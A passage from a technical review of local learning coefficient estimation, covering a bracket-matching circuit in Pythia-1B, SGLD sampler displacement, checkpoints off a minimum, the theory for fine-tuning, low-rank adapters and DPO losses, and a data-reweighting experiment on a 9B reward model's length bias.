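The corrected rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, but its average size ranged from 5.5 to 101 depending on the localization strength. The rise also disappeared when a linear component was removed, so Cai does not treat it as a change in curvature alone. The correction accounts only for noise in evaluating the loss, so any error from sampling the wrong distribution remains in the estimate.

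### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

When no exact LLC is available, as with a pretrained language model, the estimator can sometimes be tested against a known mechanism instead. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) does this with Pythia-1B. It measures how well the model predicts the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A simple algorithm solves this task, so the correct value of every intermediate quantity, such as nesting depth, is known at each position.

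Pythia-1B has 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers. Ji and colleagues located the circuit without using the LLC, by zeroing components, restoring them one at a time, and tracing which ones passed information to which others. They assigned roles to 26 components in five stages, which encode the token, update a record of open brackets, read off the required type, map it to a closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. On strings they had not used to fit the circuit, removing the record of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same dimension left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

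They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 components at all 154 public training checkpoints. They replaced the training loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the perturbed model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always an exact minimum. They also required every draw to preserve the model's predictions within limits such as a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and a change in accuracy of two percentage points.

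#### How localization sets the count

As described earlier, localization shrinks the contribution of each quadratic direction. In the notation of Ji and colleagues, the total that an ideal sampler would return is:

λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

Here μ is the curvature of a direction, τ stands for nβ, and r = 1/√γ is the radius of the localizing Gaussian.

How much of its full 1/2 each direction contributes depends on the radius:

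| τr²μ | Contribution | Contribution with r ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The true total for these three directions is 1.5. The estimate is 0.75 at the first radius and about 0.26 at the smaller one, although the loss is the same. Weak directions can also contribute more in total than strong ones if there are enough of them. An attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, and a million directions at τr²μ = 0.01 would contribute about 4,950, ten times as much as a thousand directions at τr²μ = 100.

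When τr²μ is large, the estimate counts directions, as the LLC should. When it is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures, which is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. Ji and colleagues found no range of settings where the count is complete and stops growing. The curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gap between large and negligible values, and raising τr² tenfold multiplied the count by about four at the large values of τr² they considered. This fits the unrealistic absolute LLC values that Urdshals and colleagues reported for the same family of models.

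They also found that at τr² = 10,000, the quartic part of the loss contributed about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. As long as predictions stayed intact, the estimate was almost entirely a soft count of curved directions.

#### Agreement with the circuit

At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate from a sampler with an accept-or-reject step ranked the 144 components similarly to the effect of zeroing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order). However, its rank correlation with the Fisher trace was 0.997, so at these settings it added very little to ordinary curvature. On brackets in natural text, the correlation with the effect of zeroing fell to 0.16. Both correlations with zeroing depend on the measure of distance in weight space. They were 0.86 and 0.56 when Ji and colleagues moved every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its typical size.

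The comparison over training is more relevant to stage detection. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of zeroing that component, controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Results were similar on an independent set of strings.

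Most of that agreement comes from a trend shared across the model. Replacing a component's own effect with the median effect of all components left the correlation nearly unchanged, at 0.50. Using the effect of a randomly chosen other component instead lowered it to 0.26. The median correlation was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118. A rise in one component's Fisher trace is therefore some evidence that the model is changing, but weak evidence that this particular component is changing.

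The count at large τr² was more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effect and at only 0.13 with the median effect. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effects was 0.09. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the circuit's components gaining influence along directions that the loss already constrained. Each such direction already contributes nearly 1/2 to the count, so making the loss steeper along it hardly changes the total. For the same reason, a fine-tuning run that strengthens an existing mechanism could leave the count almost unchanged.

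The measure that followed causal effects best was the sensitivity of the predictions to slightly scaling a component's output, which is not an LLC estimate. Changes in this sensitivity correlated with changes in effect at 0.97. This is not very surprising, since zeroing an output is an extreme case of scaling it. But once Ji and colleagues controlled for this sensitivity, the Fisher trace had almost no association left, at 0.07.

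Another problem was that the eight heads in the first layer are largely redundant, so removing them all together does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

Changes to weights elsewhere in a model can also change a component's geometry. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models in which some weights came from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, a component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change in its Fisher trace, earlier layers for about a third, and the rest of the model, mainly later layers, for the remainder. The Fisher traces rose late in training because of changes in the earlier layers; changes in the components' own weights would have lowered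 them. Updates to other layers during post-training could therefore raise or lower the refined LLC of a frozen head.

These results come from one model and one synthetic task, on which the final model ranks the correct closing bracket first only 59.5% of the time. They show that loss geometry and causal roles are related in a billion-parameter model, but they do not show that an LLC curve can locate a mechanism in such a model.

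### How far the sampler moves the weights

The careful measurements above kept the draws where the model still predicted well. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD in the usual way on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The table below gives the median displacement as a multiple of the typical size of a weight (its root mean square). The last column gives the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint, which was 1.38 before sampling.

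| Setting | Displacement | Chains that preserved predictions | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, step 10⁻⁵, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step 10⁻⁴, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Large sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The standard settings, which are those of the reference software for LLC estimation with γ = 100, moved each weight by several times its own size. Most of that movement was noise, but at the smaller step size the gradient was strong enough to train the model on the 128 test strings. The draws had a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

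The sweep settings failed differently. Sampling raised the full model's loss to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. If sampling raises every checkpoint's loss to roughly the same value, the estimate is just nβ times the difference between that value and the checkpoint's original loss. Ji and colleagues did find correlations of about 0.99 between the full-model estimates and minus the loss across checkpoints. The match was largely due to early training, because from step 2,000 onwards a constant loss after sampling explained only 18% of the variation on one version of the task and 49% on the other.

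Stronger localization doesn't solve the problem. Keeping SGLD within 0.05 of the typical weight size would need γ ≈ 700,000. At that strength the gradient of the loss has almost no influence, so the draws effectively come from the localizing Gaussian alone. They can still be used to measure how much random noise raises the loss, which is the small-τr²μ regime of the formula, but not to count directions. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the draws to the region directly.

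Estimates from a sampler that leaves the region can still contain some information about learning. In the sweep, a component's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, after the same controls. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates shared a slow trend with this ability but did not show when it improved. Wang and colleagues had more success with attention heads in a much smaller model of 3 million parameters, where LLC estimates led to predictions that other methods confirmed. The two results are compatible, but success at that size does not establish that the same sampler settings work at a billion parameters.

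### Checkpoints that are not minima

Cai's experiment with digit classifiers shows that the standard estimate can fail when training is unfinished. An LLC can never be negative, but the estimate averaged −3,161 after the first epoch and stayed negative through epoch 8. By epoch 40 it was 253.

One weight is enough to see why. The following is an original calculation and not a published result, although Ji and colleagues derive a similar formula with localization included. Let the loss near the checkpoint x = 0 be

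L(x) = ½μx² + gx

where μ is the curvature and g the slope. The minimum is at x = −g/μ, and its loss is lower than the checkpoint's by g²/(2μ). Without localization, the draws spread around the minimum and have an average loss of 1/(2nβ) above it. The estimator, however, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which gives

λ̂ = ½ − nβg²/(2μ)

With μ = 1, g = 0.1 and nβ = 1,000, the checkpoint is 0.1 away from the minimum, and its loss is only 0.005 above the minimum loss. The LLC at the minimum is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. Any excess loss above 0.0005 makes the estimate negative. Localization with γ = 1,000 only raises the estimate to −3.5.

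The correction term is nβ times the amount by which the sampler can still lower the loss by moving downhill. For checkpoints in the middle of a run, this term is large early on, when the slope is steep, and shrinks as training slows. The estimate therefore rises even if the curvature stays the same, which a researcher could mistake for growing complexity. A cut in the learning rate might have a similar effect, because smaller steps let the weights settle closer to the minimum.

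Scoring a fine-tuned model on its pretraining loss causes the same problem, even if both phases of training ran to completion. Suppose pretraining ends at a minimum with μ = 1, and fine-tuning then moves the weight by 0.1. The pretraining loss now has a slope of 0.1, and with nβ = 1,000 the estimate drops from 0.5 to −4.5. This drop comes from forgetting, which raised the pretraining loss by 0.005, multiplied by 1,000. The curvature is unchanged, so the lower estimate does not mean that the model has become simpler on pretraining text. A first check is to multiply the rise in pretraining loss by nβ and compare the result with the fall in the estimate.

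Imai's variance formula avoids this error in the example, where it returns exactly 0.5 without localization. But a slope also biases the variance estimate when localization is strong. For a purely linear loss, the standard estimate is −(nβg)²/γ, and Cai shows that the variance estimate is +(nβg)²/γ. Computing both from the same draws is a useful test because a slope makes them diverge.

The loss used by Ji and colleagues compares the model with its own predictions, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, including one from the middle of a fine-tuning run. But the resulting estimate measures how tightly the weights determine the model's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good at the task. Because this loss isn't the training loss, the free energy formula also no longer identifies which solution the training data favour.

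### Sampling radius and fine-tuning distance

Comparing LLC estimates from before and after fine-tuning assumes they describe different neighbourhoods. Whether they do depends on how far the sampler moves compared with how far fine-tuning moved the weights.

The optimizer roughly limits the second distance. Adam, a common choice for training language models, typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight could therefore move by at most about 0.01, and only if every step went in the same direction. Ji and colleagues' figures imply a typical weight size of roughly 0.024 in Pythia-1B, so this run would move each weight by at most about 0.4 times its typical size. SGLD at the standard settings moved it by at least 2.96 times its typical size, which is at least seven times as far. Longer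 runs or higher learning rates could move the weights further than in this example.

At those distances the two neighbourhoods are hard to tell apart. If the noise is in random directions, a draw made around the pretrained model is 2.96 units from it and about √(2.96² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.99 units from the fine-tuned model. Both sets of draws then cover much the same region. If their average losses are also about the same, they cancel in the comparison, and what remains is

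λ̂(after) − λ̂(before) ≈ −nβ [ L(after) − L(before) ]

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the estimate there goes up. It usually raises the loss on pretraining text, so the estimate there goes down. The model would seem to have become more complex on its new task and simpler on everything else, but the estimates would contain no information beyond the two losses.

A much smaller radius would keep the neighbourhoods separate. Ji and colleagues found that practically all draws preserved the model's predictions at a radius of 0.025 times the typical weight size, well below the 0.4 in the example. A short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate might still move the weights less than this. To make a comparison across fine-tuning interpretable, a study would need to report how far the draws moved, the distance between the two checkpoints in the same units, and the loss at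 the draws.

Developers usually start the matrix B of a low-rank adapter at zero so that the adapter initially changes nothing, which leaves displacement relative to the size of B undefined. For both the sampler and the fine-tuning run, it would be more meaningful to measure the size of the change in the product BA relative to the size of the frozen matrix W.

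## Proofs for fine-tuning, reward models and direct preference optimization

An LLC estimate is meaningful only if the free energy formula holds for the loss, even if the sampler is perfect. Supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and standard DPO all minimize a negative log-likelihood on a fixed dataset, so Watanabe's theorems cover them under the same technical assumptions as pretraining. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a typical list of these assumptions. The parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, the prior is positive at every optimal parameter, and the model can match the true distribution exactly. The KL divergence from the true distribution must also be an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near each optimum. Networks with smooth activation functions such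 as swish can meet this last condition, but the corner in ReLU may violate it. Language models don't match their data exactly in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

If the examples in a fine-tuning set are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the model gives all n answers together the probability exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average of −log π(y|x), so the posterior is the ordinary Bayesian one. n counts answers rather than tokens because the tokens within one answer are not independent.

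In Bayesian terms, starting from pretrained weights corresponds to choosing a prior. Strict Bayesian updating would use the whole pretraining posterior as the prior for fine-tuning. Because pretraining has so many more samples, fine-tuning could then move the weights only in directions that pretraining barely constrained. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, use a weaker prior, a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. This prior has the same form as the localization term in the SGLD estimator, but the localization term is centred on the checkpoint being measured, which need not be the pretrained one.

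In the free energy formula, this prior affects only the terms that stay bounded as n grows. To see how, take a single weight with pretrained value w₀ and let the fine-tuning loss be quadratic around its best value w∗, with curvature h. If the prior has variance 1/γ, the free energy for large n, apart from the loss term nL_n(w∗), is

½ log n + ½ log(h/γ) + ½γ(w∗ − w₀)²

The first term is λ log n with λ = 1/2. The other two do not depend on n, but they can be larger than the first. With γ = 100 and a distance of 0.5 between w₀ and w∗, the last term is 12.5, while ½ log n is only 3.5 at 1,000 examples. The first term would reach 12.5 only at about 72 billion examples.

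The constant can therefore determine which solution has more posterior weight. Suppose a larger network has two solutions with the same fine-tuning loss, at distances 0.1 and 0.5 from the pretrained weights, and the farther one has an LLC lower by 1. With the same prior, the distance term is 0.5 for the nearer solution and 12.5 for the farther one. If the other constant terms are equal, the farther solution has more weight only once log n exceeds 12, at about 163,000 examples, which is more than many fine-tuning sets contain.

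The large-n formula can fail when there is little data. With 1,000 examples and γ = 100, the posterior mean along a weak direction (h = 0.01) moves only 9% of the way from w₀ to w∗.

Gradient descent does not sample from this posterior, and Munn and Wei do not claim that it does. They believe that any reasonable fine-tuning algorithm is sensitive to information the posterior contains. The prior roughly represents the limit on how far a short run at a low learning rate can move the weights. Nobody has a principled way to choose the prior's width.

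### Choosing a checkpoint by its free energy

Munn and Wei wanted to predict which of several pretrained checkpoints would fine-tune best. Their criterion is the free energy of the region around each checkpoint under the fine-tuning loss. Its leading terms are nK_ft + λ_ft log n, where K_ft is the lowest fine-tuning loss in the region (measured as a KL divergence from the true answers) and λ_ft is the LLC for that loss. A low free energy means many nearby weights do well on the new task.

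For fully Bayesian fine-tuning, which averages predictions over the posterior, the expected test loss is K_ft + λ_ft/n to leading order. If λ_ft were 500, the complexity term λ_ft/n would add 0.5 nats at 1,000 examples and 0.0005 nats at a million. Munn and Wei acknowledge that they have no such result for ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers often do not have the fine-tuning data while they are pretraining, so Munn and Wei use the free energy on pretraining data as a substitute. They justify this with an inequality:

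K_ft + λ_ft · (log n)/n ≤ M · K_pre + D + λ_pre · (log n)/n

Here K_pre and λ_pre are the checkpoint's loss and LLC on pretraining data. M is the largest ratio of an example's probability in the fine-tuning data to its probability in the pretraining data, and D is the same for every checkpoint. The inequality is useless if M is infinite, as in Munn and Wei's example of pretraining on images of horses and fine-tuning on images of cars.

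The inequality also provides little information about complexity, because Munn and Wei assume that λ_ft is no larger than λ_pre. They try to prove the part about the losses, but their proof has a gap. It multiplies an average of log-probability ratios by M, which gives a valid upper bound only if the terms of the average are not negative.

An original counterexample shows that this gap can make the inequality fail. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which occur equally often in pretraining but 75% and 25% of the time in fine-tuning. The model has one weight w and gives the first answer probability 0.4 − w², so w = 0 is the best setting for both datasets and the two LLCs are equal. At w = 0, M = 1.5, D = 0.131 and K_pre = 0.020, so the inequality requires K_ft to be at most 0.161, but it is 0.253. The inequality holds if only the mix of prompts changes and the distribution of answers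 to each prompt stays the same, but post-training usually changes the answers too.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Munn and Wei pretrained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 64 classes of small images, using different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. They then fine-tuned the 85 checkpoints on 20 new classes. The correlation between a checkpoint's estimated free energy on pretraining data and its accuracy after fine-tuning was −0.82, and −0.89 on tasks with only 25 training images. For geometric complexity, another measure of a network's complexity, the corresponding correlations were −0.77 and −0.44. The pretraining loss often ended up at similar values across checkpoints, so it could not distinguish them. A second architecture and dataset gave similar results.

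However, Munn and Wei created the differences between checkpoints using settings already known to lower the free energy, and those settings may also improve fine-tuning for other reasons. The free energy estimate also combines the loss and the LLC, and the reported correlations do not separate the two. All the estimates were made before fine-tuning, so they do not measure how the LLC changes during it.

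### The geometry of low-rank adapters

A narrow prior changes only the constant term, but training a low-rank adapter changes the set of parameters and so can change λ itself. The smallest adapter adds a product ba to one frozen weight. If the fine-tuning data call for no change in that weight, the loss is (ba)², as in the earlier uvx example, with λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2 at the origin. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is

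4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The exponent of ε is λ, and the single logarithm corresponds to m = 2.

If the data instead require a nonzero change c, the loss is (ba − c)². At every minimum, a is nonzero, so one can use u = ba − c as a coordinate in place of b. The loss is then u², which does not depend on a. This gives λ = 1/2 again, but with m = 1.

The LLC is therefore the same whether or not this adapter has anything to learn. The multiplicity m differs, which changes the free energy by log log n, or about 1.9 at 1,000 examples and 2.6 at a million. The standard estimator does not measure this difference. At the usual starting point, where b is zero and a is random, the loss (ba)² is quadratic in b, so m is 1 and the difference disappears.

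For larger adapters, the learning coefficient λ rises with the rank of the best update. Aoyagi and Watanabe published a formula in 2005 for this coefficient for a product of two matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, it gives λ = 16,376 if the best update is zero and λ = 32,736 if the best update has rank 8. Each additional rank in the best update adds about 2,045 to λ. In this idealized setting, the LLC could indicate how many independent changes the adapter needs. But these values apply at minima, so they can be used to compare different fine-tuning tasks, not successive steps of one run.

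In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) worked out when this formula applies to an adapter inside a pretrained network. Let h be the input vector to one adapted layer, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's output. A small update BA changes the network's output by approximately gᵀBAh. If this is zero for every input in the fine-tuning data, the update has no effect on the loss.

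Ferry and colleagues collect the products of g and h into what they call the forward–backward covariance. They prove that the 2005 formula holds if every difference between the true update and another possible update changes the output on some inputs. Otherwise, the LLC at a given solution is

λ = s/2 + λ_res

where s is the number of independent directions in which the adapter's parameters change the output to first order. The second term, λ_res, is the learning coefficient of whatever singular part remains, and it can be zero.

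They illustrate this with a rank-1 adapter for a 2 by 2 matrix, where the true update has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere:

| Entries of the update that affect the output | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3/2 | 1 |
| All except the top right | 1 | 1 |
| Only the two on the diagonal | 1 | 2 |

All three rows have the same matrix and adapter, but they differ in the frozen network around them and its inputs. Two adapters of equal size can therefore have different LLCs because they sit in different layers, and one adapter can have different LLCs on two datasets.

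Ferry and colleagues also prove that the true update need not determine the whole model's learning coefficient. In a 3 by 3 example, the true update has λ = 3 and m = 2, while another update that gives the same predictions has λ = 3 and m = 3. The posterior eventually concentrates near the second update, but a sampler localized around the first would not reach it.

These theorems cover one adapted layer in a network with a single output number, and they treat the approximation gᵀBAh as exact. Ferry and colleagues tested the approximation by adapting small digit-reading networks to images rotated by 25 degrees. The error was small early in fine-tuning but grew until it was about as large as the change in output. They therefore present the theory as describing the geometry around the pretrained model, not a whole fine-tuning run.

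A sampler with an accept-or-reject step gave estimates of λ that varied strongly between layers. In a synthetic task that satisfied the theory's assumptions, with the adapter's rank equal to that of the true update, the estimates were below the values from the 2005 formula, and further below in deeper layers. They matched a simple count of curved directions. When the adapter had rank 8 but the true update had rank 1, the estimates were far above that count, as expected if λ_res is not zero.

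Ferry and colleagues used RoBERTa base, a 12-layer transformer language model, with 512 sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity. They kept the linear approximation and adapted one attention projection at a time. Every estimate was below 256, whereas the 2005 formula gives 6,112.

The number 256 is half the number of training examples, 512. Each example has one output number, so the examples can constrain at most 512 directions to first order, and each direction contributes at most 1/2. This is a problem for comparing fine-tuning runs, since an estimate could rise just because the dataset is larger. The LLC itself depends on the population loss and has no such limit. With an ordinary next-token loss, the limit would be much higher, because each answer contains many tokens and the model predicts a whole distribution for each one.

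### Preference losses as likelihoods of labels

For a comparison of two answers, y₁ and y₂, let the label z be 1 if the person chooses y₁ and 0 otherwise. The choice model behind reward-model training, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives these labels the probabilities

P(z = 1) = σ(Δ) and P(z = 0) = σ(−Δ), with Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is a proper distribution over labels. The loss is minus the log of the probability of the recorded label:

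−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ)

This is logistic regression in which a neural network computes the log-odds Δ. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) train a Gemma 2 reward model with this loss and note that at β = 1 its posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

DPO uses the same loss with a different Δ:

Δ = κ log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − κ log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]

The frozen reference model contributes a fixed number to each comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and describes its loss as a simple cross-entropy. The theorems depend only on this loss, not on its derivation from the KL-penalized reward objective.

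In both cases, the likelihood describes the labels, given the prompts and answers. The answers can come from the model under training, an older model or a person, as long as the collection stays fixed.

The other assumptions still need checking. If a person ranks four answers, developers can extract six comparisons, but these are not independent, so counting them as six separate samples overstates n. The Bradley–Terry model may also be unable to match people's choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but matching these choices would require all three to be positive, so no reward function can fit them. Using the free energy formula then requires a separate check that the variance of the loss differences shrinks near the best weights.

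### One prompt with three responses

An original example shows what the LLC of a preference loss leaves out. A model is given one prompt and has three possible responses, A, B and C. Its only parameters are the logits a, b and c, and the probabilities of the responses are proportional to e^a, e^b and e^c.

Suppose developers fine-tune the model on data that contain all three responses. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss is quadratic in the other two directions, so λ = 1.

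Now suppose they use DPO with comparisons of A and B only, and people choose A 80% of the time. The difference log π(A) − log π(B) is just a − b, because both probabilities have the same normalizing constant. With a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, the expected loss is

−0.8 log σ(κ(a − b)) − 0.2 log σ(−κ(a − b))

The minimum is at κ(a − b) = log 4. Near it, the loss is quadratic in a − b and does not depend on c or on the sum of a and b, so λ = 1/2. With κ = 1, the loss is lowest when A is four times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90.

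| Training data | λ |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on A, B and C | 1 |
| DPO, noisy labels for A against B | 1/2 |
| DPO, noisy labels for A against B and B against C | 1 |
| DPO, noisy labels for all three pairs | 1 |
| DPO, A always beats B | no minimum at finite logits |

The LLC of a preference loss therefore measures the complexity of the distinctions the model has learned to make between responses, and can miss other changes in its policy. Theoretical work on DPO often focuses on these distinctions too. For example, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) measures generalization by how often the model correctly tells preferred from non-preferred responses.

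In a real network, the same weights determine the probability of every response, so training on A and B usually changes the probability of C as well. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argues from the gradients that the DPO loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. This could leave more probability for responses that nobody compared. To detect this, a researcher would need a loss that covers the whole distribution over responses. Ji and colleagues used one such loss, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions.

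The KL coefficient κ does not affect λ in this example, but it can greatly change the estimate. The curvature in the direction that raises a and lowers b is 0.32κ². With nβ = 1,000 and a localization of γ = 100, the estimator would return about 0.38 at κ = 1 and 0.016 at κ = 0.1, although λ is 1/2 for both. Estimates from two DPO runs with different values of κ are therefore not comparable at the same sampler settings.

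### Labels without noise

If people always choose A over B, the loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which falls toward zero as Δ grows but never reaches it. The loss therefore has no local minimum, which is where *Patterning* (2026), for instance, defines the LLC.

Restricting the weights to a bounded region, as the theorems require, does not solve the problem. If Δ cannot exceed some limit R, the loss is lowest at Δ = R, where it still has a slope. The volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum is then proportional to ε, so the boundary that the researcher imposed makes λ equal to 1 instead of 1/2.

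An estimate from a finite checkpoint can also change while the model's preferences stay the same. If Δ is the only weight, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direct calculation gives estimates of about −59 at Δ = 2, −0.4 at Δ = 5 and nearly 0 at Δ = 8. The model prefers A throughout, and the estimate rises only because the loss flattens out. A researcher could easily mistake the rise and the plateau after it for a stage.

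The same can happen with inconsistent labels if a large network fits every recorded comparison, even though the population loss has a finite minimum. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, treat the flattening as a practical problem, because the DPO loss becomes less sensitive to further changes as the margin grows. Their method regulates this sensitivity during training. If a method changes its loss during training, LLC estimates at different checkpoints are comparable only if they all use the same version of the loss.

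Another option is a loss that is minimized at a finite margin, such as identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO replaces the logistic loss with (Δ − ½)², where y₁ is now the chosen answer, so the best margin is ½ even if A always wins. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO was prone to overfitting in a synthetic experiment where IPO could avoid it. In the three-response example, IPO on A and B gives λ = 1/2 even without noise. But the squared loss is not the negative log-probability of a label, so its posterior is a Gibbs posterior.

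### Online DPO

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reduces standard DPO on a fixed dataset to a form analogous to supervised fine-tuning. In online DPO, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it, the current policy generates new pairs of responses during training and a reward model labels the better response in each pair. The pairs stay fixed during each update, so every update still uses a likelihood of labels. But the next batch comes from a different distribution, so the run as a whole has no single population loss.

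In the three-response model, suppose the policy comes to choose C only 1% of the time. If it draws two responses independently, about 2% of the pairs will contain C and one other response. With noisy labels, the exact λ is still 1, because every pair appears sometimes. But the loss now has very little curvature in the direction that changes C relative to the others, so an LLC estimate with finite localization will fall towards 1/2. The fall would reflect the scarcity of comparisons with C, even if the model still ranked C correctly. A reward model that always ranks a pair the same way also produces labels without noise, so online DPO may also lack a finite minimum.

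A researcher can restore the fixed dataset by saving the pairs from one point in the run and measuring every checkpoint on them. The estimates then refer to the same loss, but later checkpoints have trained on other pairs and may be far from a minimum of that loss. If the researcher instead saves new pairs at each checkpoint, the dataset changes along with the model, so the estimates refer to different losses.

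## An intervention on a 9B reward model

Most of the evidence for LLC methods comes from observing a training run and checking whether the estimates change when the network does. A stronger test is to use the measurements to choose new training data, retrain, and see whether the network changes as predicted. In January 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced this approach in *Patterning*. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang and colleagues) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters that gave higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers.

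Patterning relies on susceptibilities, the rates at which posterior averages respond to small changes in the training data. If researchers know how each training example would affect a measured quantity, they can solve for weights on the examples that should move that quantity in a chosen direction.

### Patterning in small models

The first experiment used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from the pretraining studies. Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for individual tokens and each attention head, and identified the pattern across heads associated with the induction circuit. They then changed the weight of matching tokens in the loss. With zero weight on the strongest matches, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three instead of one or two. Susceptibilities can therefore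 identify the data that a known circuit learns from, although a simple search for repeated phrases might have found many of the same tokens.

The second experiment involves the LLC directly. Small transformers learned to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly by either checking the nesting or just comparing the counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that compares counts accepts them.

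Since both rules can reach the same loss, the free energy formula implies that the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings and compared the three models closest to each rule. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings, whose counts differ by two and which tend to close brackets too early, should raise the LLC of the counting solution. They then trained 100 models on each of three datasets:

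| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nesting up | Nesting up, counting nearly unchanged | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Counting up | Both down, nesting by more | 0.497 |

Both datasets moved the models in the intended direction. With the "almost nested" strings, the LLC also changed as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings worked, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The results support a link between the LLC and the solution that gradient descent finds. However, new training strings also change the gradients from the first step, so the experiment cannot show that the change in LLC caused the change in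 behaviour.

### From benchmark losses to data weights

For the larger experiment, Wang and colleagues started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model, and trained it as a reward model on 74,508 comparisons from the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. They note that in such open datasets the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

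They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. In the Easy split, the correct answer is longer or more formatted. In the Normal split, both answers have the same style, and in the Hard split, the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. The reward model chose correctly 87.6% of the time on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

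The method has five steps:

1. Draw weights near the trained reward model with SGLD. For each draw, record the loss on each RM-Bench split and on the training pairs.
2. For each training pair and each split, compute minus the covariance between the split's loss and the pair's loss, after subtracting the average training loss from the latter. A positive value means that more weight on the pair should raise the split's loss.
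3. Choose a target. The main one was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, which means a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on the other two.
4. Solve for the smallest change in the data weights that would produce the target to first order.
5. Retrain from Gemma on the same pairs with the new weights.

The fourth step uses a pseudo-inverse, which gives training pair j the weight

ρ_j = 1 + α · χ_jᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

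Here χ_j lists the pair's susceptibilities, χ is the matrix of all such lists, dμ is the target, and α sets the strength of the intervention.

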